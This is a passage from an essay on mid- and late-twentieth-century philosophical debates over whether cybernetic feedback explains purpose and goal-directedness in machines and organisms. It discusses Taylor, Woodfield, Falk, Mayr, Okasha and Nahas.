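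Wright also thought better of the cyberneticians' methods than of their definition. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) discusses his 1973 example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Wright said that their goal is to keep the light around them fairly constant, and that experimenters can establish this with artificial lights. He thought the function of the movement was to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha says the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators. Either way, an experimenter can find out what the plankton respond to without asking what they want or what is good for them.

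In *Teleology*, Andrew Woodfield divided theories of goals into those that define a goal by outward behavior and those that define it by something inside the thing that behaves. Rosenblueth and Wiener's theory and Braithwaite's are of the first kind, while Taylor's and Woodfield's own are of the second. Okasha explains that for Woodfield our "core concept" of a goal involves wanting something, and we extend it to other things when an inner state sufficiently like wanting produces their behavior.

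Woodfield's theory came as close as any major later theory to Taylor's 1950 position. It also allows for machines, since a machine's internal state might resemble a desire closely enough. So although Woodfield rejected the cyberneticians' definition and method, he didn't need to reject the project of comparing machines with organisms.

Nagel objected that a tadpole's development into a frog has a goal, although nothing in the tadpole's genes resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha thinks Nagel was right about the tadpole. But he thinks Woodfield could still be right that biologists who attribute goals to such processes are treating them as more like people than they are.

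Woodfield had tried to unify statements about purposes, the uses of artifacts and the functions of organs by saying that each involves something good. In *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology*, Nissen (1984) objected that "good" means desired by somebody in statements about purposes and artifacts, but beneficial in statements about organs. A cigarette, for example, can be desired but harmful.

Nissen also denied that people desire all their goals. For example, a soldier might carry out an order he loathes. If this is a counterexample to Woodfield, it is also one to Taylor's definition, unless we say that the soldier desires to obey. Taylor used "desire" broadly enough to say so, but that breadth made his definition of purpose less informative.

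Nagel thought a theory of goals had to be about behavior because we can usually recognize a goal without seeing what controls the process. Okasha answers that Nagel confuses how we find out whether something has a goal with what it is to have one. Rosenblueth and Wiener risked the same confusion with their rule about recognizing purpose from the act.

### The case for the defense

Some philosophers defended the feedback theory. In *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, Falk (1981) held that negative feedback explicates purposiveness, meaning that it clarifies the ordinary idea. He also tried to refute one of Taylor's arguments using a theory of natural signs.

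The argument was probably one from Taylor's textbook *Metaphysics*, which Falk cites. Taylor imagined a train passenger who sees white stones on a hillside spelling out a welcome to Wales. If the passenger thinks the stones rolled there by accident, he can't reasonably conclude from them that he is entering Wales. Similarly, Taylor argued, people who trust their senses to tell them about the world can't consistently believe that their eyes and ears arose without purpose.

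An obvious reply is that many signs are reliable although nobody arranged them. A tree's rings show its age because one usually grows each year. Stones that happened to roll into the shape of a message about Wales would have no such connection to where Wales is. An animal's senses do depend on its surroundings, and natural selection favors animals that use their senses to find food and avoid danger. If this reply works, a frog's eye can guide it to a fly even though nobody designed the eye to do so.

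Falk holds that evolution explains how feedback systems could arise in nature, but is not itself a feedback system and has no goal. This gives the cyberneticians an account they lacked in 1943 of where goals come from when there is no engineer. It also weakens Taylor's claim that we find goals in mindless things only by tacitly reading our own purposes into them, because the frog's ancestors survived by catching flies whether or not any human cared.

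The defense is less successful with absent goals. A natural sign requires the thing it is a sign of, or at least a regular connection with it. Tree rings can't be a sign of years that never happened, and the planet Vulcan left no traces for astronomers to respond to. Falk's approach may work for frogs, but Taylor may still have the better explanation of the astronomers.

Von Glasersfeld gave a more limited defense in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). He separated different ideas that people had grouped together as "final causes", argued that one of them was scientifically acceptable, and connected it with the cyberneticians' feedback loop. His argument supports their use of the word "teleology" and their view that goals need not involve causes in the future, but it doesn't require accepting their definition of purpose.

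Bedau, by contrast, judged the whole attempt to explain goals by self-regulation, from Wiener onward, to be "fundamentally flawed." As his examples of marbles and pendulums suggest, he blamed its avoidance of values. But he also rejected an easy way of agreeing with Taylor, the view that a system has a goal only if people care where it ends up. There are probably living things that nobody will ever discover, which have goals that nobody cares about, and caring where a marble ends up doesn't give it a goal.

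Taylor's own claim was narrower: he said only that we rely on human purposes when we find goals in inanimate objects. His definition doesn't make a cat's purpose depend on anyone's interest in the cat, but it implies that an undiscovered microbe has no purposes unless it has desires and beliefs. Bedau would have found that hard to accept.

### Why biologists kept the idea

While philosophers were criticizing the definition, some leading biologists credited cybernetics with making talk of goals respectable. Colin Pittendrigh, who studied the daily rhythms of animals, introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958 for the goal-directedness of living things. He complained that biologists had been willing to say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. He thought they had confused describing behavior as directed to an end with claiming that the end causes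 it.

Nahas recounts that in 1974 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr declared the problem of teleology solved, and said that concepts from cybernetics and the language of information theory had made the breakthrough possible. Mayr adopted the word "teleonomic" for a process that owes its goal-directedness to a program, by which he mainly meant instructions in an organism's DNA. The program exists before the process begins, so the goal does not have to cause anything from the future.

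Mayr, however, did not accept the feedback definition. Okasha reports that Mayr thought negative feedback makes a process more precise and helps it reach its endpoint despite disturbances, but does not make it goal-directed. For Mayr, a process is goal-directed because a program starts and guides it. The program is inside the organism, so Mayr also departed from the behavioristic method.

In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) even made a distinction that would have helped Taylor against the stopped clock. He wrote that every process caused by natural laws ends sooner or later, but that an endpoint is not always a goal. A rainstorm ends and day follows night, but the storm isn't aiming at dry weather, nor the night at morning.

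Mayr also avoided the words "purpose" and "intention" when writing about the behavior of plants and animals, because he thought they raised irrelevant questions about psychology. He called such behavior "goal-directed" instead, a term he considered purely descriptive. This removed most of what Taylor had objected to. Someone who calls a salmon's migration goal-directed, without implying anything about what the salmon wants, is not offering a theory of human purposes.

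Nahas concludes that neither Pittendrigh nor Mayr carried over the most distinctive features of the 1943 account. They mainly took reassurance from cybernetics that talk of goals need not imply causes in the future or a vital force in living matter. A working thermostat shows this even if thermostats have no purposes and the 1943 definition is wrong. Biologists who wanted to justify talking about goals needed only one such example, even though a single counterexample would refute the definition.

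Biologists could also rely on natural selection to explain why organisms have the mechanisms they do. They rarely had to decide whether something like a roulette wheel has a purpose, the kind of case that made the definition look absurd. Most of them studied animals that nobody credits with the elaborate plans that the definition couldn't explain in humans.

By 1948, according to Nahas, the cyberneticians had largely stopped discussing teleology in their work. In 1944 Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann had thought of founding a Teleological Society, and the first of the postwar Macy conferences, where the cyberneticians met, had "Teleological Mechanisms" in its title. Nahas tentatively suggests that "information" replaced "teleology" as the term linking machines with living things, and had the advantage that it had not been debated for two thousand years. Some years later Rosenblueth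 wrote a chapter on homeostasis, the way the body keeps its internal state steady, without mentioning purpose.

Mayr thought philosophers had made little progress because they ignored biology and used teleology "to exercise their logical prowess." The complaint is partly fair, but it is an odd one to make about the 1950 exchange. The roulette wheel, the clock and the torpedo all came from the 1943 paper, and two of its authors were not biologists. Taylor was answering a claim that purpose is the same in machines and organisms, so he was right to test it on machines.

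The idea of a program didn't settle the matter either. Nagel pointed out that the knee jerk is a programmed response, though it doesn't seem to have a goal. Mayr's theory therefore covers more than it should, which is the same kind of problem the weighted wheel raised. Okasha adds that many people now find the notion of a genetic program doubtful.

### Recent judgments

Philosophers of biology now pay much less attention to goals than to functions, though Okasha observes that the two received equal attention in the middle and later twentieth century. He suggests that the decline of cybernetics partly explains the change, and mentions Justin Garson's view that the main theories of goal-directedness had conceptual flaws. Philosophers of science also like to analyze the words that scientists use, and biologists constantly write about functions but seldom mention goals.

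A theory of function can't simply replace a theory of goals. Okasha notes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what goal they have. A swallow flying south does have a goal, and we can describe reaching a warmer place equally well as the goal of the flight or of the swallow.

Okasha also questions Mayr and Nagel's shared assumption that there is a real class of goal-directed things in nature for a theory to describe. Both thought they already knew, apart from a few hard cases, which processes are goal-directed, and they tested their theories against those judgments. Okasha takes seriously the alternative that people project goals onto the living world, either as a bias that science should get rid of or as a useful way of thinking about things that don't literally have goals.

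That is a broader form of Taylor's suspicion about torpedoes, and it is a problem for both his critics and his allies. If our judgments about marbles and thermostats reflect only how closely these things resemble us, then a theory does not fail just because it classifies a marble in a surprising way. It would seem less absurd to call a weighted roulette wheel purposeful, as Rosenblueth and Wiener were willing to do, and also less absurd to call only people purposeful.

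Nahas reached a much more definite verdict in 2025. He is sympathetic to the cyberneticians' method and denies that they simply confused organisms with machines. He distinguishes claiming that two things are alike from claiming that two relations are alike. Gloves are to hands as socks are to feet, so someone who knows that socks warm the feet can infer that gloves warm the hands, without thinking that a glove is a kind of sock. The cyberneticians likewise compared a torpedo's relation to a ship with a cat's relation to a mouse, knowing that torpedoes and cats have little else in common.

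But Nahas thinks the comparison leaves out the agent when it is used to explain purpose. Like Jonas and other European critics, he holds that a goal has to belong to something that benefits from reaching it, and that artifacts get their purposes only from such agents.

The conclusion follows if every artifact's purpose is borrowed. Rosenblueth and his colleagues denied this when they called the torpedo intrinsically purposeful, so the argument can't refute them unless Nahas has an independent reason for saying that a torpedo isn't an agent. His reason is that an agent pursues a way of life, through many activities that fit together over its whole life cycle. A torpedo does only one thing and has no way of life.

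This gives Taylor's objection to calling torpedoes purposeful a different basis from his own. Taylor would have said that a torpedo has no purpose because it has no desires or beliefs, and Ducasse had said much the same about a squirrel that buries nuts without knowing that winter is coming. For Nahas, burying nuts can be purposeful because of its place in the squirrel's life, whatever the squirrel believes about winter.
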